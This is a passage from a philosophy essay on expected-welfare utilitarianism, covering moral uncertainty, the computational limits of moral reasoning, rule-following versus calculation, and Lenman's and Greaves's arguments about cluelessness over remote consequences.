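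The case shows that, when in doubt, you should not always choose the option most likely to be best. If Jill followed that rule, she would risk John's life for 10 extra units, because B and C each have an even chance of being best and A has none. The rule doesn't factor in how much is at stake if the chosen option turns out not to be best.

The rule can still go wrong when Jill knows more. If p is the probability that B is the cure, the expected utility of B is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which exceeds A's 90 only if p is above 0.95. If she is 80 per cent sure that B is the cure, B is four times as likely as C to be the best drug, but its expected utility is only 60, so she should still prescribe A.

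### When to find out more

Suppose a test could show for certain which drug is the cure. Jill would then prescribe that drug, and John would get 100 instead of 90, so the test is worth up to 10 units. Its downsides include John's discomfort and any harm to patients who have to wait. If these total 3 units, testing has an expected utility of 97, and the definition requires Jill to test. If they total 12, testing has an expected utility of 88, and she should prescribe A straight away.

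A less reliable test can be worthless. If it is right 90 per cent of the time and points to B, then B has an expected utility of 80, and Jill would still prescribe A, as she would have without the test. A test that is right 98 per cent of the time raises B's expected utility to 96, which is 6 more than A's, so the test is worth up to 6. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) explain in *Moral Uncertainty* that information has positive expected utility only if there is some chance that it will change what you do.

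On the belief-relative reading, the value of a test also depends on how confident Jill already is. Suppose she is 99.9 per cent sure, for no good reason, that B is the cure. By her own credences, prescribing B immediately has an expected utility of 99.8, so even a perfect test would add only 0.2. If the burden of testing exceeds that gain, she ought to skip the test. On this reading, therefore, overconfident people, who most need to check, have the least reason to do so.

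### Bad beliefs and wrong acts

A defender of the belief-relative reading could reply that someone who acts on bad beliefs is acting stupidly, not wrongly. This distinction has some merit. In an example from Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?*, you give a friend pills that you justifiably believe are painkillers, but they are rat poison and he dies. You are not to blame, and you weren't even stupid, since your evidence supported your belief.

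Wishful thinking is harder to excuse. Suppose Chloe wants tonight's fares and talks herself into believing that the chance of a rough crossing is 5 per cent, although the forecast supports 40 per cent. By her estimate, sailing has an expected total of 16.1 and waiting has 9, so sailing is right on the belief-relative reading. On her evidence, sailing has an expected total of only 2.8, so it is wrong on the evidence-relative reading. The second verdict seems better, because Chloe had the forecast in front of her and Ana and Ben would share the danger.

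Culpable ignorance is more complicated because the agent may be at fault for the gaps in her evidence. Suppose Jill has not opened a safety bulletin that warns that B kills people with John's condition. Everything she has read makes it 99 per cent likely that B is the cure, which gives B an expected utility of 98, well above A's. But if the bulletin is still on her desk, she could also read it before choosing. If she thinks it would settle the matter, reading it is worth up to 2 units, which could easily justify five minutes of her time.

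If she threw the bulletin away last week, she no longer has that option. The evidence-relative reading implies that throwing it away was wrong and that prescribing B today is right. Some people will find this too lenient, but judging today's act by the evidence she could have had would again make rightness depend on something Jill can't see when she has to choose. It seems better to judge the two acts separately and blame her for what followed from the first.

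A sincere fanatic may be mistaken about facts, values or both. Suppose a man believes that burning three witches will save his village from plague. If he were right about the plague, burning them might well maximise total welfare, so on the belief-relative reading he may be doing the right thing. The evidence-relative reading avoids this because his evidence does not support the belief that witches cause plagues. But someone raised in an isolated community where every trusted adult reported seeing witchcraft work might have evidence that does support it. The evidence-relative reading then seems to imply that the burning is right. Its defenders can call the burning a catastrophe but not wrong, which is probably the hardest consequence for them to accept.

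But a fanatic's belief that outsiders' suffering doesn't count does not make his act right under the definition. Although the probabilities in the formula can vary with the agent's information, the sum always includes everyone's welfare. If he maximises his own group's welfare but outsiders lose more than the group gains, his act is wrong however sincere he is.

The evidence-relative reading therefore fits the definition best, although it is harder to apply. Jill may know how confident she feels without knowing how confident she should be given her evidence, and she may have no time to work it out. The philosopher Fred Feldman argues more generally that replacing actual utility with expected utility doesn't answer the objection that utilitarianism is impractical.

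### What a better-informed adviser should say

The best argument for the fact-relative sense of "ought" comes from advice. Suppose a pharmacist knows that B is the cure, and Jill phones to ask what she ought to prescribe. He should answer "B". But if "ought" referred only to Jill's present evidence, the true answer would be "A", and the pharmacist would be helping her by saying something false. Jill seems to be asking what she would do if she knew the facts. She might want a test for the same reason, to learn which drug would cure John.

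A defender of the evidence-relative reading can point out that the pharmacist's answer is itself new evidence. Once Jill hears it and trusts him, prescribing B is right in all three senses. The definition also applies to the pharmacist, who should give whatever answer has the highest expected total welfare on his own evidence, which is normally the truth. But suppose the line is so bad that she has a 10 per cent chance of hearing "C". Naming the drug then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. If he can't spell it out or call back, he should let her prescribe A.

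This explains what the pharmacist should do, but it doesn't fully explain what Jill was asking. The simplest answer is to accept that people use "ought" in the fact-relative sense but deny that this sense determines whether an act is right. If it did, rescuing a drowning child who grew up to be a murderous dictator would have been wrong, even though the rescuer could not have known.

### When the doubt is about morality

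The probabilities in the formula concern only facts. Jill knows what she is trying to achieve, but many people are also unsure what to aim for. They may not know whether an animal's welfare matters as much as a person's, or whether a promise has any weight apart from its effects. MacAskill and colleagues think such doubt should be common, because thoughtful people disagree about ethics and most of us are too confident. In research they cite, people who said they were 98 per cent certain of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

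MacAskill and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Jill's. Susan has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. She is sure that she should maximise total welfare, but she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Total if chimpanzees don't count | Total if they count equally | Expected choiceworthiness |
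|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

An option's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for it are according to a moral theory. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, Susan multiplies each option's score on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. She should therefore split the drug, although she knows that this isn't the best option on either view.

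The main alternative is to follow whichever theory you find most likely. This ignores the stakes, as the rejected rule did in Jill's case, and the result depends on how you count theories. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten, so under this rule she should kill. She then notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent. The other theory is now the most likely, so she shouldn't kill, even though both versions of utilitarianism favour killing and her combined credence in them is still 60 per cent.

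If moral doubt works like factual doubt, we can calculate the value of moral inquiry. If Susan could find out whether chimpanzees count, she would get 50 or 100 units with equal probability, an average of 75. That is 1.5 units more than she gets by splitting the drug, so finding out is worth up to that much to her.

Finding out which moral view is true can be worth millions of dollars. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a foundation whose leader can spend 10 million dollars either on malaria prevention, which would give people 100,000 extra years of healthy life, or on getting 380 million hens out of cages. She is 99 per cent sure that the hens' improved conditions have no moral value. If they do have value, she thinks the benefit to each hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year, or 3.8 million years in total. Malaria prevention therefore has the higher expected value, at 100,000 years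 against 38,000. But if she could find out the truth first, she would have a 1 per cent chance of gaining 3.7 million years by switching to the hens. That chance is worth 37,000 years, or 3.7 million dollars at the 100 dollars per year that malaria prevention costs.

### Comparing stakes between theories

These calculations assume that the numbers from different theories are on the same scale. This is reasonable in Susan's case, because the two views agree about humans and she can treat a unit of Anne's welfare as equally important on both.

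Doubts about what welfare is may be manageable in the same way. Bykvist, in *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism*, considers someone choosing between a museum and a spa. On Mill's view that some pleasures are of higher quality, the museum is worth 10 and the spa 2. If only the quantity of pleasure matters, the museum is worth 4 and the spa 5. She should then go to the museum if she thinks the chance that Mill is right is more than one in nine. The two views differ about what is good for her, but both are meant to measure the same thing, so the expected-welfare definition could account for this kind of doubt by averaging W_i over theories of welfare.

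Even closely related views can be hard to compare, though. Hedden considers someone who is unsure whether to maximise total or average happiness, and who could increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If one unit of total happiness matters as much as one unit of average happiness, she should increase the population unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident that the average is what matters. We could multiply the average by some large number to balance the theories, but neither theory specifies which number to use. The same difficulty arose with Ana's and Ben's utilities, which also had no common unit.

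The choice of unit can reverse a verdict. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, ordinary morality scores killing someone at −1,000 and letting someone die at −1. A person who doubts this distinction might suspect that letting die is as bad as killing, so that both score −1,000. Or she might suspect that killing is only as bad as letting die, so that both score −1. Either way the doubtful theory ranks all acts in the same order. Now suppose she is evenly split between that theory and ordinary morality, and can kill one person to save five:

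| Doubtful theory's score for each death | Expected score for killing one | Expected score for letting five die |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −1,000 | −2,502.5 |
| −1 | −500.5 | −5 |

With the first scale she should kill, and with the second she shouldn't.

One proposed solution gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. This is relative utilitarianism with theories in place of people, and it has a similar flaw. Suppose one theory counts only humans, and another also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals scores 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. If we shrink the second scale to match the first, the 100 humans count for only 20 on the second theory. Someone who became convinced that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter less than she had thought.

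Some theories may not fit on any such scale. Someone who thinks murder is absolutely forbidden may refuse even the smallest risk of committing it, whatever the possible benefit, and this violates the continuity axiom. Hedden concludes that maximising expected choiceworthiness can't be a general guide. MacAskill and colleagues use it only where theories are comparable, and propose methods modelled on voting for other cases. That restriction seems reasonable, but it excludes many of the disagreements between utilitarians and their critics, where people most want guidance.

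### Credences that change with the option

The examples so far use the same credences for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that credences in moral theories should depend on the circumstances and can even differ from one option to another. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital. It can save either a store of insulin, which many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues, or an unconscious patient in another room.

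The robot uses two theories. Act utilitarianism, which requires calculating the consequences of each act, has a credence of 0.6. Under it, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which requires following rules where they exist and calculating where they don't, has a credence of 0.4. Under it, the insulin scores 4 and the patient 3. The insulin scores higher under both theories, and weighting the scores by credence gives it 2.2 to the patient's 1.2.

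But the robot has very little computing power, so its calculations are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its score depends on calculation, then rescale the credences to add up to 1. Both scores for the insulin depend on calculation, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the patient, only act utilitarianism's score does, because the two-level theory relies on a simple rule about saving lives. The credence in the two-level theory rises to about 0.87, and the credence in act utilitarianism falls to about 0.13. The patient now scores 2.61 and the insulin still scores 2.2, so the robot saves the patient.

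This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a wide class of methods, including maximising expected choiceworthiness, can violate the principle if context can change credences freely. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined, and don't regard it as a defect. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, because a larger share of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

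The comparison is not convincing. Men and women applied to different departments in different proportions, but a theory can't have a 40 per cent chance of being true when the robot considers one room and an 87 per cent chance when it considers the other. If the weights are the same for both options, an option that scores higher on every theory must also have the higher average. The rooms differ in how far the robot can trust its forecasts, and the formula already accounts for that in P(w | a). If the blockade may end soon, the insulin should score less on both theories. Saving the patient may then score higher on both, in which case choosing it would no longer go against either theory.

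### Whether moral ignorance excuses

Several philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, hold that what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on your beliefs or evidence about other matters, but not on your moral beliefs. Weatherson argues that a good person cares about things like other people's suffering, and that wanting to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a conscientious person can care about both, and that someone who realised her act was wrong but felt no reason to change would also be lacking something.

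Hedden tentatively takes a similar view to Weatherson and Harman, but for a different reason. If we can know basic moral truths by reasoning alone, everyone's evidence already supports them, whereas Jill could never work out which drug is the cure just by thinking. On an evidence-relative standard, Susan might then be unjustified in being evenly split. But the answer to a long calculation also follows by reasoning alone, and an engineer who isn't sure she calculated correctly should still build the bridge stronger than her figures require.

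Harman objects that someone who believes a wrong act is morally required doesn't care enough about the features that make it wrong, so the belief can't excuse the act. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, and that Hitler would be to blame for the Holocaust even if he was certain it was right. But they think a person who has done her best to find out what matters and has failed has done all we can expect of her.

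The expected-welfare definition is compatible with Weatherson and Harman's view of which acts are right and with MacAskill and colleagues' view of blame. If it is true, and everyone's welfare counts equally, Susan should have given Charlotte the whole dose, for a total of 100 instead of 98. Splitting the drug was wrong by a small margin, but it was a sensible choice for someone with her doubts. She had considered the arguments on both sides. A fanatic who has never listened to the people he means to harm doesn't have that excuse.

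## What agents with limited reasoning power should do

Jill could not tell which drug was the cure because she lacked the information she needed. An agent can also have all the information she needs and still be unable to draw the right conclusion from it. Suppose a storm is due tonight, and Chloe has to collect people from 15 jetties and bring them home. Her chart shows every distance, which is enough information to determine the shortest round trip. But she could visit the jetties in about 1.3 trillion orders, and checking one order a second would take her about 41,000 years.

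The expected-welfare definition judges acts by what the agent can work out, which is ambiguous in a case like Chloe's. On an ideal reading, her information includes everything that follows from it, so taking any route but the best is wrong. Probability theory suits this reading because it gives a probability of 1 to anything that follows from what is certain. On a capacity-relative reading, the definition counts only the conclusions she could reach with her own skills in the time she has. A decent route that she found in ten minutes may then be the right one.

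### How fast the work grows

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) treats moral choices as computational problems and examines how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with their size. He begins with an agent who can consult an oracle that instantly gives the value of any act's outcome. With n possible acts, she needs n questions if she can do only one act, and at most about n² if she can do up to two.

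The agent's task becomes harder when she can combine any number of acts and a combination can be better or worse than the sum of its parts. With n acts, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Four acts give only 15 combinations, or 64 plans if the order matters, but 30 acts give over a billion combinations even if it doesn't. If a combination can have any value, no method can avoid asking about every plan, because any plan she hasn't asked about might be the best. But values rarely vary so freely. If the acts don't affect one another, she can ask about each act separately and do all the ones that help.

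Real agents have no oracle, so they must forecast. Stenseke gives a version of the trolley problem with eight yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining, whether the train operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. Such facts can be represented in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts affect which, with a probability for each link. Calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating them to within a guaranteed error. If the agent sees only part of a changing world and plans for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case, however long it runs. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He is more cautious about people, because nobody knows how closely human moral thinking resembles these calculations.

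A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. "Quickly" here means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. For example, a computer can quickly check that a given route is shorter than 40 kilometres, even if it is hard to find one. The problems that a computer can always solve quickly form the class P. Stenseke assumes, as most computer scientists do, that P and NP are different. If so, no method quickly solves every case of an NP-hard problem.

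Nobody has proved this assumption. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on the blog Computational Complexity. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that beat this limit.

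The results above don't depend on that hypothesis, and the new algorithms are still too slow to show that P equals NP. They also make no practical difference. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

NP-hardness also concerns a problem's worst cases, so Chloe's choice may not be hard. Stenseke lists several reasons why. The problem may be small, like the trolley case with eight facts, or it may have a helpful structure. If 20 yes-or-no facts form a chain in which each affects only the next, a computer can work along the chain in roughly 80 steps instead of going through about a million combinations. Fortnow remarks in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that, apart from codebreaking, we are running out of real-world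 problems for which we would still need P to equal NP.

The complexity results rule out a method that always finds the best act quickly, but they don't show that people usually fail to find it. Whether they do depends on how many options they have and how the effects of those options interact, and Stenseke's models don't measure either for ordinary life.

### Breadth, depth and a budget

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) ask how an agent should use a limited amount of thought. They represent the world as a graph. Each node is someone or something that matters morally, and two nodes are linked if the state of one can directly affect the other. An act changes some nodes, and its effects spread along the links one step at a time. The true value of an act is the total welfare over infinitely many steps, with later steps counting for less.

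The agent can simplify this in two ways. She can merge several nodes into a group, but then has to treat everyone in the group alike. Breadth, b, is the number of nodes and links left on her map. She can also stop following the consequences after a certain number of steps, which is her depth, H. Kanwal and colleagues suggest this limit on the two together:

αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

B is the agent's budget, α is the effort needed to put each item on the map, and β is the effort needed to follow it. The exponent p, which is at least 1, determines how fast the effort rises with depth. With a fixed budget, an agent with a more detailed map can't look as far ahead.

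Regret is the true value of the best act minus the true value of the act the agent chooses. One way of dividing the budget is better than another if its average regret is lower across the situations she may face. The model therefore uses both readings of "can work out", with ideal reasoning setting the target and the budget determining how close an agent can be expected to come.

Their main example is about moderating a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a connector, who is the only link between the two pairs. On a scale of polarisation, the extremists start at 1, the connector at 0.6 and the moderates at 0. Sanctioning someone immediately sets their polarisation to 0.2 and cuts their influence on others. But it also creates resentment, which pushes polarisation back up and fades by only 5 per cent per step. The scores are negative because they count polarisation, and disagreement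 between linked people, as losses:

| Who is sanctioned | Horizon of 2 | Horizon of 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.765 | −1.304 | −1.348 |
| The extremists | −0.297 | −0.581 | −0.634 |
| The extremists and the connector | −0.088 | −0.715 | −0.955 |

A planner who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because this quickly stops polarisation from reaching the moderates. One who looks ten steps ahead leaves the connector alone, which is also best in the long run. The short-sighted choice has a regret of about 0.32.

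Kanwal and colleagues attribute the reversal to the connector's resentment, which spreads slowly through the network. When we run their model step by step, the order changes at a horizon of 7, and most of the damage by then is to the extremists. After six steps, the extremists' polarisation is about 0.57 if the connector is sanctioned and 0.31 if not, because a sanctioned connector has less power to draw them back towards the middle. The moderates are still less polarised then if the connector is sanctioned, at 0.04 instead of 0.12.

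Some invented costs show how the budget matters. Suppose each item on the map costs 1 to include and 1 more for every step ahead, and the planner has a budget of 50. For simplicity, we count only links between groups:

| Map | Breadth | Furthest horizon | Who the planner sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people separately | 11 | 3 | The extremists and the connector |
| Extremists, connector, moderates | 5 | 9 | The extremists |
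| Extremists with connector, moderates | 3 | 15 | The extremists and the connector |

The most detailed map leads to the wrong choice because the planner doesn't have enough reasoning power to look far enough ahead. With the crudest map, the planner can look far enough ahead but can no longer treat the connector differently from the extremists. The map in between works because it ignores only differences that don't matter here.

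This example shows only that a lack of computing power can reverse a choice. Kanwal and colleagues chose the numbers, and they assume that the planner knows exactly how people will react, so looking further ahead never introduces errors. In real life, forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they reach. The scoring also departs from the expected-welfare definition because each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. A loss at step 20 therefore has only about an eighth of the weight of the same loss today.

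### Whether moral theories are ways of saving effort

Kanwal and colleagues suggest that rival moral theories are strategies for agents with different amounts of reasoning power. Act utilitarians put their effort into considering many people. Contractualists, who ask whether an act can be justified to each person, consider a few people in depth. Deontologists save effort by ruling out some acts in advance. Virtue ethicists rely on trained habits that need no forecasting, and care ethicists concentrate on close relationships.

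Kanwal and colleagues call these sketches caricatures, but the sketches may still explain some disagreements. Two people who both want to maximise total welfare could disagree about a new road because one has considered more villages and the other has looked further into the future.

But the proposal takes the true welfare function as given, and many of the theories disagree about what that function is. In *Bounded Morality*, contractualists rank acts by how the worst-off person fares. In the earlier choice between options X and Y for Ana and Ben, X had the higher total, but the worst-off person did better with Y. Ranking by total welfare and ranking by the worst-off person would therefore give different answers however much computing power an agent had.

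A deontologist would also deny that moral rules are shortcuts. If a rule against killing were only a quick way to avoid bad results, an agent with unlimited computing power would not need it. Deontologists who treat the rule as basic think it would bind that agent too. The mathematics of *Bounded Morality* fits this view better than the paper's commentary does, because any act that breaks a rule scores minus infinity, however much computing power the agent has.

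Rules can also take a lot of reasoning to follow. Stenseke points out that "do no harm" is simple to state, but applying it means working out what will harm people and what they would consent to. Kanwal and colleagues note that checking rules takes more work as the agent considers more people and longer periods, and that eventually every available act may break some rule.

The idea that moral theories are strategies is therefore most useful to someone who already accepts the expected-welfare definition. She can use it to judge when she might do better to think like a contractualist or a deontologist, but it gives neither of them a reason to become a utilitarian.

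### Rules, habits and two levels of thinking

Utilitarians had long argued that people should not calculate the effects of every act. The English philosopher R. M. Hare gave the best-known version of this argument in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an archangel, who has unlimited knowledge and powers of thought and no bias towards himself, and a "prole", who has ordinary human weaknesses to an extreme degree. The archangel can work out the best act every time, but the prole has to rely on simple principles he has learned, such as keeping promises and telling the truth.

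Hare thought we all resemble each of them to some extent. At the intuitive level, we follow firm principles without asking whether doing so maximises welfare in each case. At the critical level, when we have time and can trust ourselves, we choose which principles to teach and decide what to do when they conflict.

Following a rule can be better than judging each case on its merits. Suppose Chloe has a rule against sailing at night after a storm warning. Out of 100 such nights, sailing would be 20 units better than waiting on 10 and 30 units worse on the other 90. If she ignores the rule and judges each night correctly 80 per cent of the time, she sails on 8 of the good nights and 18 of the bad ones. She gains 160 units and loses 540, so she would have done better to follow the rule. Her judgement would have to be right more than 93 per cent of the time to beat it.

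She can follow the rule without departing from the expected-welfare definition, because her record is part of her information. Only 8 of the 26 nights that look safe to her are good ones, so sailing on such a night has an expected loss of about 15 units. Once she takes this into account, she should stay in port under the definition as well as under the rule.

One problem with Hare's theory is that Chloe has to judge when a case is unusual enough to think like the archangel, and she may be worst at this when she is tired or has something to gain. Stenseke adds that quick intuitions are only as good as the process that produced them. People often trust a rule because it has worked so far, but they rarely know how the alternatives would have worked. He calls this "optimistic conservatism". The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could keep the two levels apart, since it is hard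 to feel that lying is terrible while regarding that feeling as a useful device.

Peter Railton argued in a 1984 article that, most of the time, a consequentialist doesn't need to think like one. He describes Juan, who spends money on an extra trip to see his wife, Linda, when she is feeling low. The money would do more good if he gave it to a charity that digs wells. Juan goes because he loves her, without calculating anything. But he would change how he lives if he came to believe it was not morally defensible. Railton calls such a person a sophisticated consequentialist.

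Juan's love for Linda may lead to more good over his lifetime than a disposition to weigh each visit to her against the wells his fare could pay for, because people who always calculate may make poor husbands and burn out as donors. But the trip may still be wrong by the expected-welfare definition. If Juan could have sent the money without damaging his marriage or his character, and knew that it would do more good, the definition required him to send it. Railton accepts that a person can have the character he ought to have and still do the wrong thing because of it, which Derek Parfit called "blameless wrongdoing". This follows from using one standard for both acts and dispositions, though some people will think it separates right acts from good people too sharply.

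Rule consequentialists avoid this result by judging acts against a set of rules. On a view that Brad Hooker has defended, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the highest expected value if nearly everyone accepted them. Breaking one of these rules is therefore wrong even when it would do more good than following it.

J. J. C. Smart called such obedience "rule worship". If the rule is meant to promote welfare, and Chloe knows that breaking it tonight would save a life with no bad effects, it seems strange for her to obey it. A rule consequentialist can add an exception for cases like this, but if she adds one whenever breaking the rule would do more good, her rules will require the same acts as the expected-welfare definition. Hooker would allow fewer exceptions, because people can't learn or trust a rule that has too many. That is a good reason to teach simple rules, but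 it is less clearly a reason to call an act wrong when the agent knows that it would do the most good, even after counting all its effects on learning and trust.

### Deciding how long to think

Anyone who counts thinking as an act faces a regress. Before setting off, Chloe could ask whether another ten minutes of planning would be worth the delay. Answering that also takes time, so she could ask whether that time is worth spending, and so on. *Bounded Morality* does not solve this problem, since its budget includes the reasoning needed to use a map and a horizon but not the reasoning needed to choose them. That choice can also depend on the true state of the world, which the agent may not know.

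Chloe doesn't have to prove that each step is worthwhile before taking it, so the regress need not stop her from acting. Suppose her past trips suggest that ten more minutes of planning would gain 4 units of welfare on average, and that the delay would lose 6. Then setting off now is better than planning, even if she never makes this comparison and leaves only because she always leaves at nine. A habit can end the regress, and we can judge the habit by its results.

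The regress does show that nobody can use the definition as a complete method for making decisions, because at some point an agent has to act on something she hasn't calculated. The same limit applies to every theory that requires people to deliberate, including one that requires them to check their acts against a list of duties.

### Standards that nobody can apply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that morality should give people guidance they can use. This counts against telling Jill to prescribe whichever drug is in fact the cure, but it seems to count equally against telling Chloe to take the shortest route. She can't follow that instruction either, even though her chart contains the answer. If we prefer an evidence-relative "ought" because people can act on it, the ideal reading is hard to accept for the same reason.

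Stenseke makes a similar demand, which he calls the Moral Tractability Thesis. If a theory is meant to guide people, they should have the resources to solve the problems it sets them. If they don't, we should revise the theory.

A defender of the ideal reading can reply that a standard may be useful even if nobody can fully meet it. Chloe can't find the shortest route, but she can see that one route is shorter than another and keep improving. A quick method from 1976 never produces a round trip more than one and a half times as long as the shortest. The reply is weaker for forecasting, where finding an approximation with guaranteed accuracy can also be NP-hard. Stenseke also asks how close to the best is close enough, since an approximation might achieve 50 units of welfare when 100 were possible.

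The capacity-relative reading doesn't need such a threshold. Chloe should aim for the most she can expect to achieve with any method she could use in time, so 50 is good enough if she can't expect to do better, but not if she could reach 60. The ideal reading is still useful for measuring how much welfare other people lose because of her limits. A large regret is a reason to buy a computer before the next storm, even if nobody did anything wrong in this one.

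However, the capacity-relative reading makes the formula less precise. The axioms of expected utility theory describe agents who see everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone halfway through a calculation may have inconsistent credences, and then the expected welfare of her acts has no single value. She can often tell which of two acts looks better, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover her.

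### Different duties for different abilities

Suppose Dan has the same chart and kind of boat as Chloe, but also a laptop that finds the shortest route in a second. On the capacity-relative reading, Dan acts wrongly if he takes the route that Chloe would be right to take. This seems unfair to Dan, and perhaps also to the people on Chloe's jetties, whose lives matter as much as those of the people waiting for Dan.

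But duties already vary with ability in less controversial cases. A strong swimmer may have to jump in after a drowning child, while someone who can't swim should throw a rope. The same principle applies to both, but their duties differ because their options do. Likewise, finding the shortest route is an option for Dan but not for Chloe.

Chloe could sail the shortest route only in the sense that a burglar could open any safe by dialling the right numbers. Her boat can follow the route, but neither she nor the burglar can choose the right sequence for a reason. It would be odd to say that Chloe did wrong by failing to hit on it by luck.

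A more serious worry is that the capacity-relative reading requires too little of people who reason badly. If Chloe never learned to read a chart, less seems to be required of her tonight. Much as with Jill's discarded bulletin, tonight's act may be right, but Chloe was wrong to neglect learning if she could have foreseen that people would depend on her. She may also be able to phone Dan. If a two-minute call would give her the best route, she can work it out in the relevant sense, and relying on her own bad arithmetic is wrong.

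The capacity-relative reading also has to distinguish between what a person can't work out and what she merely doesn't. A man who would see that his joke was cruel if he thought for a moment has the capacity to see it. But if a small child could not have understood, even with an adult's prompting, that pulling the cat's tail hurts the cat, the capacity-relative reading implies that she did nothing wrong. That seems acceptable for a child, but it is harder to accept for an adult whose reasoning is so poor that he can't see why a serious assault is harmful. On the ideal reading, the assault is wrong but he is not to blame, which is closer to what most people would say. The ideal reading is therefore better in this case, though the capacity-relative reading is better in the case of Chloe and her 15 jetties.

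## Remote consequences and very small probabilities

Unlike the distance between the jetties, most of the consequences of Chloe's actions aren't shown on any chart. If she drops Ben off ten minutes late, he delays other people on his way home, and they delay others. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and, as in the non-identity problem, even a few seconds' delay will almost certainly mean that a different child is born. Everything that child does follows partly from Chloe's lateness. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves argues that even helping an old lady across the road has effects like these, and that the number of births it changes will probably grow with each generation.

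### Lenman's objection

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this fact to argue that consequentialism is false. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) break his argument into steps, which are roughly these:

- Acts that change who is born usually have vast effects that nobody can foresee.
- Many of the most important acts change who is born, and a great many trivial acts help to cause such changes.
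- The effects we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.
- According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
- If consequentialism is true, then, we can hardly ever know whether we are acting rightly.

Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust had an enormous effect on who was born. Consequentialism would therefore imply that we can't know whether he acted wrongly. But we do know that he did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

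One reply is that a remote event isn't a consequence of an act if other people's free choices come in between. MIT OpenCourseWare objects that our reason to relieve a famine doesn't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it. The reply wouldn't help the expected-welfare definition anyway, because that definition adds up all the welfare in an outcome, whatever caused it.

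Others have suggested that an act's effects fade with time, or that the good and bad ones cancel out. But the effect of bringing people into existence who would not otherwise have lived does not simply fade, and random effects rarely cancel completely. Suppose an act has 10,000 remote effects, each equally likely to raise or lower total welfare by 1. On average, the net effect will be about 80 units above or below zero, and with a million such effects it will be about 800. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

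Unknown remote effects are a serious problem for anyone who judges acts by their actual consequences. Under the expected-welfare definition, only expected consequences count, and unknown effects can cancel in expectation even if they don't cancel in fact. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. If both acts have the same probability p of producing a dictator who lowers total welfare by D, each has an expected loss of p × D. These losses are equal however large D is, so the small benefit to the old lady decides the matter. Likewise, nobody had reason to think that the Holocaust would make the remote future better, so the foreseeable suffering is enough to make it wrong.

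Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. In its general form, the principle contradicts itself. If you know only that I'm about to take a book from a shelf, you could give red a probability of a half by dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red", or a tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that we still need some restricted version of the principle, since we use one for coin tosses and for interpreting medical trials. It seems equally safe to use one in the old lady's case, because each story about helping her has an exact counterpart about walking past.

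### When the evidence conflicts

Greaves uses the term "simple cluelessness" for cases like the old lady's. In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think one act's remote effects will be better than another's and different reasons to think they will be worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

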